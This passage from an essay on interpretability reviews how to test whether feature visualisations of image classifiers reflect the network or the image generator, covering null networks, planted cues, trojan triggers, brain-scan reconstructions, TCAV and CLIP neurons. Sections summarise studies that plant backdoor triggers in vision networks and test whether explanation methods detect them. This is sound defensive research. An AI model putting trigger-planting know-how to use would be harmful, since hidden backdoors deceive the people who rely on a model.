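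Nguyen and colleagues ran a test of this kind to find out whether the whole objects, natural colours and sharp textures in their pictures came from the neurons or from their generator. They trained three networks of CaffeNet's design, each with 2,000 classes, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the quarters for the first network, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third.

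The generator was trained only on unaltered photographs, yet the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. Pictures for the ordinary classes in the same networks often looked normal. The generator therefore doesn't make every neuron's picture show whole objects and natural colours.

The result is less reassuring about objects that occur together. In the flag-and-statue calculation, the best image is x = Sa, where a describes the network and S describes the generator. Training the network on altered photographs changes a, which changes the picture even if S adds a statue to every flag. Testing whether the grass around a lawn mower comes from the generator would require a network trained on lawn mowers without grass. If that network's pictures still contained grass, the grass would probably be coming from the generator.

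In their supplement, Nguyen and colleagues looked at classes whose generated pictures show only fragments, such as patches of fur for a dog breed. They suspected that the training photographs were the cause, since only 2% of those for "school bus" and 4% of those for "Irish terrier" show the whole object in a typical view. They moved these photographs into new classes, did the same for three other objects, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The new classes yielded whole buses with wheels and windows, and standing terriers. But the new bus class started with only about 26 photographs (2% of about 1,300), which they had to multiply by making altered copies, so the network may have learned those particular buses. The share of typical views also can't fully explain the fragments, since "cup", at 18%, had fragmented pictures and "joystick", at 19%, had whole ones.

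Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes close to using a null network. They trained a network on a tenth of ImageNet until it classified all of its training photographs correctly but only 20.2% of new ones. Its pictures were worse than those of a normally trained network but still recognisable. In the normal network, pictures of the classes it classified least accurately looked as good as pictures of those it classified most accurately. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to near-identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Either way, a clear picture of a class does not show that the network classifies it well, which matters for a class like power.

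### Planted cues and heat maps

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on images with planted cues unrelated to the class. In one task the network estimates bone age from X-rays of hands, and they added the hospital tag "MGH" to the training images of children before puberty. In other versions they added a pair of stripes or blurred the background. Before testing any explanation, they checked whether each network relied on the cue by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measuring how often the answer switched to the class paired with the cue. They counted a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

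They then computed heat maps for images with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The scores are structural similarities, with 1 for identical maps:

| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| X-rays, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
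| Dog breeds, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the X-rays, all four methods produced maps closer to the ideal when the network relied on the tag. On the dog photographs the difference was small, and gradient maps came closer when the network ignored the tag. A viewer who saw the tag highlighted on a dog photograph would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

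These comparisons also assume that the user already has images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore gave 200 people explanations of a dog-breed classifier and asked how readily they would recommend it, from 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, participants who had not been warned about possible cues gave a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. Among those who had been warned, only the group using TCAV clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this work and offers more hope that some explanations can reveal unknown cues.

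Two separately trained networks will give somewhat different explanations even if nobody has planted an anomaly in either. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, allowed for this by training 12 reference networks that differ only in their random seed. They calculated a suspect network's anomaly score by dividing its average distance from the references by the references' average distance from each other, so distances of 0.6 and 0.5 give a score of 1.2. They counted a network as detected if it scored higher than every reference network.

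One of the five methods they tested was a form of feature visualisation called a caricature, which makes a new image whose activations in some layer resemble those of a given photograph. For four kinds of subtle change, the methods detected this many networks:

| Method | Hidden trigger (6 networks) | Class number written in the corner (4) | One class left out (3) | Faces blurred (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
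| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the networks with drastic changes, such as training on very noisy images, were easy to detect, but most of these also had noticeably lower accuracy, which would reveal the change without an explanation. The zeros for missing classes are partly due to the test images. With 50 photographs drawn from 1,000 classes, the chance that any of them shows the missing backpack is only about 5%. But a second test measured how often the anomaly score was higher on affected images than on others, and for backpacks the result ranged from 41 to 67%, where 50% is chance.

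A method can also detect that a network is different without showing what the difference is. Caricatures picked out all six networks with a trigger, using photographs that did not contain it. But when Denain and Steinhardt tested whether the methods could be used to identify images with the trigger, caricatures from most layers did little better than chance, while heat maps scored 94% or more. The caricatures differed in some way, perhaps because these networks had been trained by a different procedure, but a viewer could not have identified the trigger from them.

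### Planted triggers and synthetic pictures

The closest test of whether synthetic pictures lead people to the right answer comes from Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 associations, called trojans, in a ResNet50 by altering a small part of its training data:

- Four small patches, such as a smiley that makes the network answer "bullfrog" on any photograph.
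- Four visual styles, for instance the texture of elephant skin over the whole image, which leads to "ice cream".
- Four ordinary objects, for example any fork in a photograph, which leads to "cicada".

The patches and styles changed the network's answer in 82 to 100% of test images, and the objects did so in 31 to 43%. Nine methods then generated pictures for the affected classes without access to images containing the triggers. For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

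No method helped people succeed more than 50% of the time on average. The 2017 Fourier method showed no convincing success, but a related method was among the best. Both raised the same class score in the same classifier. The related method differed mainly in storing the image as a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so how the image was stored largely determined whether people found the fork.

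The other leading methods use a generator to make a patch and paste it into many photographs, keeping what changes the classifier's answer across all of them. A generator can therefore help, but Casper and colleagues warn that even a patch people recognise may work through a hidden pattern rather than the object they see in it. To address this, one of their methods searches for real image patches that the network processes similarly, pastes them into photographs and keeps those that fool the classifier.

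Heat maps did poorly here too. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on images containing the patches, and most struggled to locate the patches better than an edge detector did.

No method recovered the style trojans. This is discouraging for ARTstract, because the possible shortcut of telling print from brushwork is stylistic, and people would probably miss it in the pictures.

A competition built on the same benchmark added four object trojans whose triggers the entrants did not know. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of the five entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One entry made pictures with a generator, while the other, TextCAVs, instead ranked words by how strongly the class responds to them. Both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs,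 for example, kept concepts that affected the trojaned network more than an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. Five entries are too few to show that this comparison explains their success, but it would remove much of what any network or generator produces regardless of the trojan. The entry that used a generator also beat the previous best result of 49% on the original 12 trojans.

Two other entries identified three triggers each. One used very weak constraints and misidentified the potted plant as a Christmas tree. The other, FEUD, misidentified the carrot as a basket. Like SD-AM, FEUD uses a diffusion model to refine the optimised image, but it guides that model with CLIP's description of the image, whereas SD-AM with a prompt uses the name of the class.

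A planted association is arbitrary. A generator prompted with "lawn mower" wouldn't normally draw a spoon, so a spoon in the picture is good evidence about the network. A statue in a picture prompted with "freedom" is weaker evidence, because the generator might draw one anyway. The network had learned the trojans strongly and people had only eight options to choose from, so finding a weak association without a list of candidates would probably be harder.

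### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 5%, a thousand tests on noise give about 50 false findings.

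*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results. Heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that search for the part of a network responsible for some behaviour have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own example, a BERT language model with random weights was given 300 sentences from film reviews. Many measurements of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe trained on the activations could tell the two apart to some extent. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but different words still cause different activations in a random network, and a probe can learn to use these differences.

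Correcting for the number of tests removes such chance correlations, but it doesn't solve the problem with the probe. Suppose a probe is right for 75% of sentences with the trained network and 65% with a random one. The trained network appears to add 25 points compared with guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, but only 10 compared with the random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that comparing probes on trained and random networks eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

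The paper still considers this test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all fit the trained network better than the random one. It suggests more specific comparisons, such as with a network that has one block randomised or a copy from partway through training. For the freedom classifier, the natural choice is to keep the frozen layers and retrain only the last one on shuffled tags. Pictures from this null network would still contain whatever ImageNet features and activation maximisation produce together. Any consistent difference between them and the original classifier's pictures would have to come from what the original's last layer learned about the tags.

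### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

Research on reconstructing images from brain activity closely parallels SD-AM. A person looks at photographs in a scanner, a statistical model translates the brain activity into numerical features, and a generator turns these into a picture. In a method by Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto, one set of features gives a rough starting image, which Stable Diffusion then redraws, guided by a second set that represents a text description. The brain takes the place of the classifier and, like the classifier in SD-AM, has no further influence once the generator starts.

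In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested this method and a similar one, Brain-Diffuser. They shuffled the measurements at each point in the brain separately, which removed any information about which photograph the person had seen. They then fed the shuffled data to Takagi and Nishimoto's method, generated five pictures for each photograph and kept the closest match, as Takagi and Nishimoto had done with the real data. Some of the pictures they kept were convincing reconstructions.

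The photographs help explain this because they come from a large dataset that, by the team's analysis, covers only about 40 kinds of scene, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis. If all 40 kinds were equally common and each shuffled scan produced a picture of a random kind, the best of five pictures would match the kind of scene in about 12% of the photographs (1 − (39/40)⁵). That would be enough to fill a page with impressive examples. Brain-Diffuser's developers had not selected pictures in this way.

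Shirakawa and colleagues also tried both methods on a dataset whose test images share no categories with its training images. The pictures still looked realistic but no longer resembled what people had seen. The methods turned even plain geometric shapes into realistic scenes. An older method without a text-guided generator produced less realistic pictures but reproduced the main structures in both datasets.

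The failure can begin before the generator. A linear translator of the kind they analysed can only predict weighted sums of the features it saw in training:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the features of the training images and the brain activity determines the weights m. Suppose the features are the amounts of flag and statue, and every training image has 0.8 as much statue as flag, for example (1, 0.8) or (2, 1.6). Every weighted sum then has the same proportion. The translator would predict (1, 0.8) or a multiple of it even for someone looking at a flag alone. In this case the statue would come from the training images of the translator, and changing the generator would not remove it.

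A common measure of success counts a prediction as correct if its features are closer to those of the true image than to those of another test image. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed one kind of scene from the training data, the translator often never identified that kind correctly, yet it frequently still scored above chance on this measure. In a harder test, the predicted CLIP features had to match the true image better than any of 8,859 training images, and almost 0% of predictions passed.

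In another test, the recovery check, they bypassed the brain by computing the correct features directly from a photograph and giving them to the generator. The text-guided methods produced pictures with similar subjects but different details, so even a perfect reading of the brain would not have recovered the photograph. The older method came close to the original.

According to the review *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), the less a picture depends on the brain, the closer it generally comes to the generator's typical image for the category, which still looks realistic and can still score well on similarity.

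### What each control rules out

The flag-and-statue example shows how much each control can establish. The network responds only to flags, so a = (1, 0). The generator associates flags with statues at a correlation of 0.8, so the picture is (1, 0.8) and its class score is 1.

Replacing the trained network with a null one that responds to neither object gives a = (0, 0), and the picture becomes (0, 0). This shows that the picture depends on what the network learned. But the statue in the original picture still comes from the generator. A null network tests only the picture as a whole, so anyone who used it to check the statue would wrongly conclude that the statue came from the trained network.

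Replacing the generator is a more direct test of where the statue comes from. If the new generator's correlation is 0, the statue disappears, which shows that the first generator had added it. If the correlation is 0.6, the picture is (1, 0.6), and the statue remains even though the classifier still ignores it. A statue that remains is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it, especially when both generators learned from the same web images. If the statue disappears, that is not conclusive either, because the second generator may be poor at drawing statues.

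When a prompt steers the generator, researchers can leave it empty or replace it with the name of another class. Replacing it is more informative because the generator still works as usual and only the word changes. Suppose the prompt "freedom" produces a statue in 60% of pictures made from the freedom starting image and 58% of those made from the fitness starting image, while the prompt "fitness" produces one in 1 or 2% from either. Nearly all the difference then comes from the prompt. If the statue instead appears often only when both the starting image and the prompt are for freedom, the classifier might have supplied an upright shape that the generator turned into a statue in response to the prompt.

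Using several seeds shows whether a picture was a fluke and lets an experimenter compare rates. If the prompt alone produced a statue half of the time and adding the classifier's starting image raised this to three quarters, the experimenter would need almost 60 pictures in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. In SD-AM, activation maximisation and Stable Diffusion each start from random noise, so redrawing one starting image 60 times would not show whether a different starting image leads to the same result.

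Selecting the best pictures can undo the benefit of making so many, as the shuffled brain scans show. Researchers can prevent this by fixing in advance the number of pictures and the rule for choosing among them. Casper and colleagues made 100 pictures per method and kept the ten that scored best on the quantity being optimised, and Nguyen and colleagues published 120 pictures chosen at random. Neither rule depends on which pictures look right, although Nguyen and colleagues had first chosen their method's settings for image quality. Judges should also not know which class or network each picture is for.

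The artist Tom White re-scores images before including them in *Atlas of Perception*, which shows about fifty visual concepts from an image-text model by Google. In *Reprogramming Sensory Habits* (2025), an interview with the curator Luba Elliott, he says he includes only images that he has verified activate the concept they represent, which he calls "self-activating". This rules out the possibility that the generator painted over whatever raised the score. It does not show that everything in the picture affects the score, because (1, 0.8) and (1, 0) both score 1. White also says he chooses the concepts' nicknames afterwards, so an image can pass the test and still have a misleading name.

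Removing one element at a time and re-scoring the image addresses this problem. The score stays at 1 without the statue and drops to 0 without the flag, so it depends on the flag and not the statue, which the null-network control did not reveal. The edit itself can also change the score, so it helps to fill the gap in several ways and to remove another area of the same size for comparison.

Removing an element can still fail to reveal its effect when either of two elements is enough for a high score. Suppose the score equals the amount of flag or the amount of statue, whichever is larger. If an image has a flag amount of 1 and a statue amount of 0.8, removing the statue leaves the score at 1, wrongly suggesting that the classifier ignores statues. Adding the same amount of statue to an image with neither object raises the score from 0 to 0.8, which shows that the classifier does respond to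 statues. Re-scoring should therefore include additions as well as removals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this redundancy overdetermination and describes it as common inside neural networks.

### A proposed design for the freedom picture

The table below applies these controls to SD-AM's picture for "freedom". It is a proposed design, and the entries are predictions, not results. "Starting image" means the image that activation maximisation produces, before Stable Diffusion redraws it.

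| Control | Expected if the classifier supplied the statue | Expected if the generator or prompt did |
|---|---|---|
| Null network: the same frozen layers, with the last layer trained on shuffled tags | Statues become much rarer | About as many statues if the prompt supplied them; fewer if the generator adds statues to flags |
| Different generator, trained on other images | Statues, or clear parts of them, remain | Statues give way to another symbol, unless both generators have the same association |
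| Empty prompt | Statues remain, perhaps less distinct | Statues disappear if the prompt supplied them |
| Wrong prompt: freedom starting image with "fitness", and the reverse | Statues appear with the freedom starting image | Statues appear with the word "freedom" |
| No classifier: random noise as the starting image, with the prompt "freedom" | Few statues | About as many statues as in SD-AM's pictures |
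| Several seeds, about 60 per condition | The statue usually stands where the starting image has some upright shape | Its position and pose vary with the seed |
| Blind selection: pictures drawn at random, described by people who do not know the class | More mentions of a statue than for the null network's pictures | No more mentions than for the null network's pictures, if the prompt supplied it |
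| Re-scoring prompted pictures | Those with a statue have higher freedom scores than those without | No clear difference |
| Re-scoring with the statue removed | The score drops more than when another area of the same size is removed | The score hardly changes |
| Re-scoring unrelated images with a statue added | The score rises | The score hardly changes |

Swapping the network, generator, prompt or seed tests whether the picture depends on the classifier, and editing the picture and re-scoring it tests whether the picture is right about the classifier. These two halves of the table can give different results. For example, the picture would be right by coincidence if the classifier's score dropped when a statue was removed, but the generator would have drawn the statue from the prompt anyway.

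If the statue came from the prompt, it would still be unclear whether SD-AM can show anything the classifier has learned. To find out, one could plant an association by pasting a small spoon into some of the training images for freedom and retraining the last layer, then re-score images to confirm that a spoon now raises the freedom score. SD-AM would then make pictures for freedom, and people who did not know about the spoon would describe them. If they often mentioned a spoon, that would be strong evidence that SD-AM can show something the classifier has learned, since neither the word "freedom" nor the generator's usual associations would suggest a spoon.

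If nobody mentioned the spoon, a recovery check would help to show where it was lost. The check would run a real painting containing a spoon through Stable Diffusion at the same strength and with the same prompt. If that spoon also vanished, the redrawing alone would be enough to erase it. If it survived, the more likely cause would be that activation maximisation never put a recognisable spoon into the original starting image.

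## Checking cultural readings against training images and other evidence

Nobody planted the cultural associations that people report finding in feature visualisations, so they can't be tested against a known answer as the planted spoon can. But people can look for them in the training images, as several researchers have done.

### People behind fences and deserts in sunglasses

In *Towards Open Computer Vision Methods*, Offert and Bell made pictures for several classes of Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and selected those that suggested something odd in the data. The picture for a fence class showed a fence's regular structure and what looked like people confined behind it. They then checked the class's roughly 1,300 training images and found that between 1% and 5% show people behind fences, depending on what counts as "behind".

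The people can't have come from a generator, because Offert and Bell used only hand-written constraints such as jitter and smoothing. They conclude that a person behind a fence makes an image more fence-like to the classifier. The count makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because the effect also depends on how often people appear behind mesh in other classes. Suppose 3,000 training images show wire mesh, with 1,000 in the fence class and 2,000 in other classes, for instance in photographs of caged animals. People stand behind the mesh in 30 of the fence images. If they also do so in 20 of the other images, fence images make up 60% of the mesh images with people (30 of 50), compared with 33% of all mesh images. If they do so in 120 of the others, the share with people is only 20% (30 of 150), and a classifier would do better to treat a person as evidence against a fence. Painting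 the people out and re-scoring the images would settle this, but Offert and Bell report no such test.

Offert and Bell also gave one of the images to Google's reverse image search, which returned the Wikipedia entry on chain-link fencing, although the person in the image is more prominent than the fence. They call a connection between Google's system and ImageNet "unverifiable but likely". But any system that recognises wire mesh could have returned the same entry, whatever its training data.

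In the same network's picture for "sunglass", sunglasses merged with body parts and the lenses reflected landscapes. The reflections match the training images, many of which are close-ups where the lenses mirror the surroundings or the photographer. Offert and Bell first took the landscapes for deserts, but later withdrew this reading because it came from context they had supplied themselves.

Some independent evidence suggests that the body parts in the synthetic picture reflect what a classifier uses. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) reports that heat maps for "sunglass" cover both the glasses and the face around them. When the face was missing or hidden, the classifier chose classes such as "shoe shop" or "loudspeaker". These errors occurred on real photographs, so they are better evidence of ordinary behaviour than the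 synthetic picture is. But the photographs also differ in other ways, so editing the face out of a single photograph would better isolate the effect of the face.

An experiment with noise shows how easily viewers can read something like the desert into an image. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), people in the United States and India looked at images made from random noise and said whether each showed a sports ball. None did, so a pattern across many answers reflects what the viewers expected. The Americans' answers produced a brown or orange ball, like those used in American football and basketball. The paper links the difference between the two groups to cricket, the most popular sport in India, which uses a red ball. Expectations could similarly affect what viewers see in a blurred lens in a feature visualisation.

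### Arms on dumbbells and drapery in portraits

In an older case, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, the Google article that popularised such pictures, showed several made for the class "dumbbell", all of which included a muscular arm. "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it", they wrote, but they did not report how many training images included an arm. The art historian Spratt (2018), in *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks*, later presented this guess as the explanation, writing that the network treated the arm as essential because most online images of dumbbells include one.

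In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested the network's response with TCAV, which measures sensitivity to named concepts. The concept "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This supports the claim that arms raise the score, but not the guess about the training images. Arms could matter even if many photographs showed dumbbells lying on the floor, for example because a single bent arm might help to separate dumbbells from barbells, another ImageNet class.

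Fabian Offert had tried the approach on art in 2018. He fine-tuned Inception v3 on portraits, landscapes and still lifes from the Web Gallery of Art, 1,400 of each, and the network reached 95% accuracy on images held back from training. The picture for "portrait" showed faces and, to his surprise, drapery. The training image with the highest portrait score, Moretto da Brescia's *Christ with an Angel*, has two faces and three prominent pieces of drapery.

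This check is better than a count in that it uses the network's own scores. But when a painting contains both faces and drapery, we can't tell which of them raised the score. Offert and Bell later described the emphasis on drapery as heavy and contrasted it with the natural assumption that a portrait classifier relies mainly on faces. Testing whether it does would require covering the faces and the cloth separately in many portraits.

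### The same units before and after fine-tuning

Another way to find out what a network learned from art is to compare it before and after training on art. Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet on RASTA, a collection of 80,000 artworks in 25 styles. Before and after fine-tuning, they made pictures for the same channels with the same method and settings, and recorded which 100 artworks activated each channel most.

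After fine-tuning, a flower-like shape in one channel had become the pediment of a house, and the artworks that activated the channel most showed buildings. Other channels began responding to blue mountains or to red and blue drapery. A channel that had already responded to arches shifted to larger ones, and 46 of its top 100 artworks stayed the same. Two unrelated lists of 100 drawn from the roughly 70,000 training images would share 0.14 images on average (100 × 100/70,000), so the fine-tuning had adapted this channel rather than replaced it. The early layers hardly changed.

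Because the method stayed the same, a difference between two pictures of a channel must come from the new weights or from chance in the optimisation. It does not follow that the network has learned everything that is new in the picture. In the flag-and-statue calculation, where the best image is Sa, a change of Δa in the network changes the picture by

SΔa

Suppose the network learns during fine-tuning to respond only to flags, so that the change in its response to flags and statues is Δa = (1, 0). If the generator has a correlation of 0.8 between the two, the picture changes by (1, 0.8). A statue then appears only after fine-tuning, although the network has learned nothing about statues. Gonthier and colleagues used no generator, but a hand-written constraint can also distort a difference by spreading it to neighbouring pixels.

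Chance during training also affects the pictures. Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned the network twice under each of five sets of training settings. Pictures of one channel showed houses after some runs and flowers, a mixture or abstract patterns after others. They could differ greatly even between two runs with identical settings. A single pair of pictures therefore shows what happened in one run, which may differ from what a network usually learns from paintings. Fine-tuning another copy on new photographs would also help show which changes come from the paintings, since some may come from further training of any kind.

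If the freedom classifier's inner channels stayed frozen, as described, comparing them would reveal nothing. Only pictures of the classes themselves could reflect the art and the advertisements.

The artworks that most activated one of the drapery channels contained many figures in blue dresses, and Gonthier and colleagues mention the Virgin Mary as an example. This evidence supports only the reading that the channel responds to blue cloth, though a historian might call it a channel for Mary because blue is her traditional colour. To tell the two readings apart, one could compare the channel's activation for Marys in red or white with its activation for other women in blue.

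The readability of the pictures was a poor guide to how much a network had learned about art. A GoogLeNet trained only on RASTA classified 45.3% of artworks correctly, compared with 31.0% for the ImageNet network with only its last layer retrained and 55.2% for the fully fine-tuned one. Yet the pictures from the network trained only on art were much harder to interpret, even for a channel that responded mostly to Japanese ukiyo-e prints. When Gonthier and colleagues kept just the early layers from ImageNet and trained the rest from random weights, the pictures again showed recognisable drapery and checkerboards.

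### Neurons for people, places and ideas in CLIP

Classifiers like these learn from a fixed list of classes, whereas CLIP learns from images and their captions, which mention politicians, countries and moods as well as objects. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's vision network that respond to one subject in very different forms. A "Spider-Man" neuron, for example, responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero and the written word "spider". They judged 76% of the 50 neurons they sampled interpretable, and another 18% responded to several unrelated things.

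An ordinary feature visualisation of such a neuron tends to jumble the different forms or show only one. The team therefore steered the optimisation towards a theme such as faces, text, architecture or nature. To do this, they trained a probe on an early layer to tell images of the theme from ordinary images, then maximised

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the early layer, f computes the neuron's activation from them, and w holds the probe's weights. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of each early activation on the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

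Suppose the early layer has one feature for raised corners of the mouth and one for eyebrows, each with an activation of 1 and a probe weight of 1 for "face". If a happiness neuron has the gradient (2, 0), the second term is 1 · 1 · 2 + 1 · 1 · 0 = 2, all of it from the mouth. Without the gradient, the eyebrows would contribute as much as the mouth. The researchers therefore choose to put a face in the picture, and the neuron influences what kind of face it is. A smile in this picture is some evidence that the neuron responds to smiles, but the presence of a face is no evidence that it responds to faces. The themes come from particular photograph collections, which may add their own biases. Steering unrelated neurons towards faces would show what the face probe produces by itself.

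One claim based on a synthetic picture is unusually convincing. An early visualisation of a neuron for South Africa contained the text "Imbewu", which the team did not recognise and later learned is the name of a South African television drama. They therefore could not have read it into the picture, and the method used no image generator or caption that might have supplied it.

Goh and colleagues also relied on other evidence for most of their cultural claims. For one of the neurons that respond to parts of Africa, they sorted more than 400 images by hand without knowing how strongly each image activated it. Flags and country names dominated the strongest activations, but the far more common medium activations depended mostly on the ethnicity of the people shown. A picture of what activates the neuron most would show the flags but not what it responds to in most photographs.

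Another neuron responds to images of the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also of "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether the association extended beyond this neuron, the team compared the whole layer's activations for pairs of written words. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. "Terrorism" and "Muslim" scored about 0.98, but this means little because any two words in black type on white have a lot in common. After the team subtracted the average activations for 10,000 English words, "terrorist" and "Muslims" scored 0.52, the highest value for any word that does not contain "terror". This is good evidence of an association in the network, at least for written words, and it does not depend on a synthetic picture.

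Goh and colleagues also intervened in the network. They identified which neurons CLIP combines to match an image with a sentence such as "I feel powerful", and one of those for "powerful" responds to lightning. They artificially raised the activation of the strongest neuron in each combination they display, using a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. When they pasted the word "trash" over 1,000 photographs, CLIP's answer changed to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases.

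Pictures of single neurons can also leave out things a network has learned. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, says that CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but the team never found a neuron for the city. They suspect the information is spread over many neurons.

### Cultural concepts in recent work

Later studies look for such spread-out concepts with sparse autoencoders, whose features need not match single neurons. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in CLIP that responds to the Brandenburg Gate, the uniforms of German national teams and Oktoberfest, but not to other European landmarks and sporting events. A similar feature responds to Brazilian scenes. No such features appeared in DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. The paper concludes that CLIP has learned "genuine cultural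 associations rather than just visual similarities".

These findings rest on example images, so an image prior cannot have produced them. They suggest that the feature responds to more than one visual cue, since a stone gate and a beer tent look nothing alike. Still, the two may be linked by little more than a word. If captions describe both as "German", a network trained to match images with captions would tend to represent them similarly. The feature may also seem absent from DINOv2 only because the search used an autoencoder, which can miss features.

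Schneider (2026) notes in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* that digital platforms often use CLIP for art-historical search, although it is unclear whether CLIP encodes formal, iconographic or affective concepts. Schneider tests seven explanation methods with localisation tasks and studies of human viewers. Localisation tasks can check whether a heat map falls on an angel, but they suit melancholy less well because it may have no correct location in the image.

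A network can also group images by features unrelated to a historian's question. Toumarkine and Vidal-Gorène, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), used VGG-16 and four other networks to trace how Islamic ornament influenced 19th-century European ceramics. The activation maps often emphasised the contrast with the background, or the framing, over the ornament. This may be partly because they converted the images to greyscale before grouping them, which removed the vivid colours for which Ottoman Iznik ware is known. The maps show where activations were large, but showing that the background determined the grouping would require editing the images. Still, a cluster of plates that a historian took as evidence of artistic influence might instead reflect similarities in how museums photographed them.

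### Evidence that needs no synthesised picture

For each of these readings, we can ask whether the network uses a cue, such as a flag, and separately whether it responds to a meaning, such as freedom, that many different cues can convey. Four kinds of evidence can help answer both questions, and none of them requires generating an image from noise.

| Evidence | What a positive result shows about a flag | What it would take to show something about freedom |
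|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information about flags | The probe recognises freedom in images whose symbols were absent from its training |
| Concept vector | The class score rises as activations move towards those of flag images | The same holds for several sets of images that share the meaning but no symbol |
| Controlled edit | The score drops when the flag is gone | The score changes when the scene's meaning changes and the flag stays |
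| Retraining | The response to flags weakens once the suspected images are gone | Freedom remains recognisable without the most common symbols |

Unlike probes, concept activation vectors connect the concept with the class score, so they can bear on what the network uses. In the procedure of Kim and colleagues, the user collects images of the concept, sometimes only 30, and some random images, and records their activations in one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction that leads most directly across its boundary towards the concept. For each image of a class, the sensitivity to the concept is

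S = ∇h · v

where h is the class score as a function of the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

Suppose the layer has two channels and the vector for "flag" is (0.6, 0.8). For four images of freedom, the gradients are (1, −0.5), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, −1). The sensitivities are 0.2, 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, so the TCAV score is 3/4. Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with new random images and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

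In the freedom classifier, the TCAV score for the activations just before the last layer can only be 0 or 1, because the gradient of the class score there is the same list of weights for every image. Reporting the size of S and comparing it with the sizes for random concepts would be more informative, as would using an earlier layer.

The significance test also does not correct for flaws in the concept images. If every flag photograph includes a pole and some sky, the vector may point towards poles and sky in all 500 runs. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept vectors can mix one concept with another, depend on where in the image the concept appears, and differ in effect between layers. Training the vector to separate flags from other hanging cloth would keep out some of the features that appear alongside flags.

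The problem is worse for abstract concepts. Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, which the researchers connect with the suits and ties a CEO may wear. The vector may capture business clothing and nothing about running a company. A TCAV score for "authority" in the class "power" could likewise be high because of suits.

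Controlled edits do not require defining a concept by examples. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) swapped the colours of ImageNet images and ranked the classes by how much the change affected them. The same edit would test how the freedom score depends on the colours of Delacroix's flag. Testing whether the score depends on the flag's meaning would require keeping the flag and changing the scene, for instance from a crowd breaking open a prison to soldiers guarding one. If both images had the same high freedom score, the classifier would be responding to the flag regardless of what it stood for. A change in the score would be harder to interpret, because the new scene would also contain new objects.

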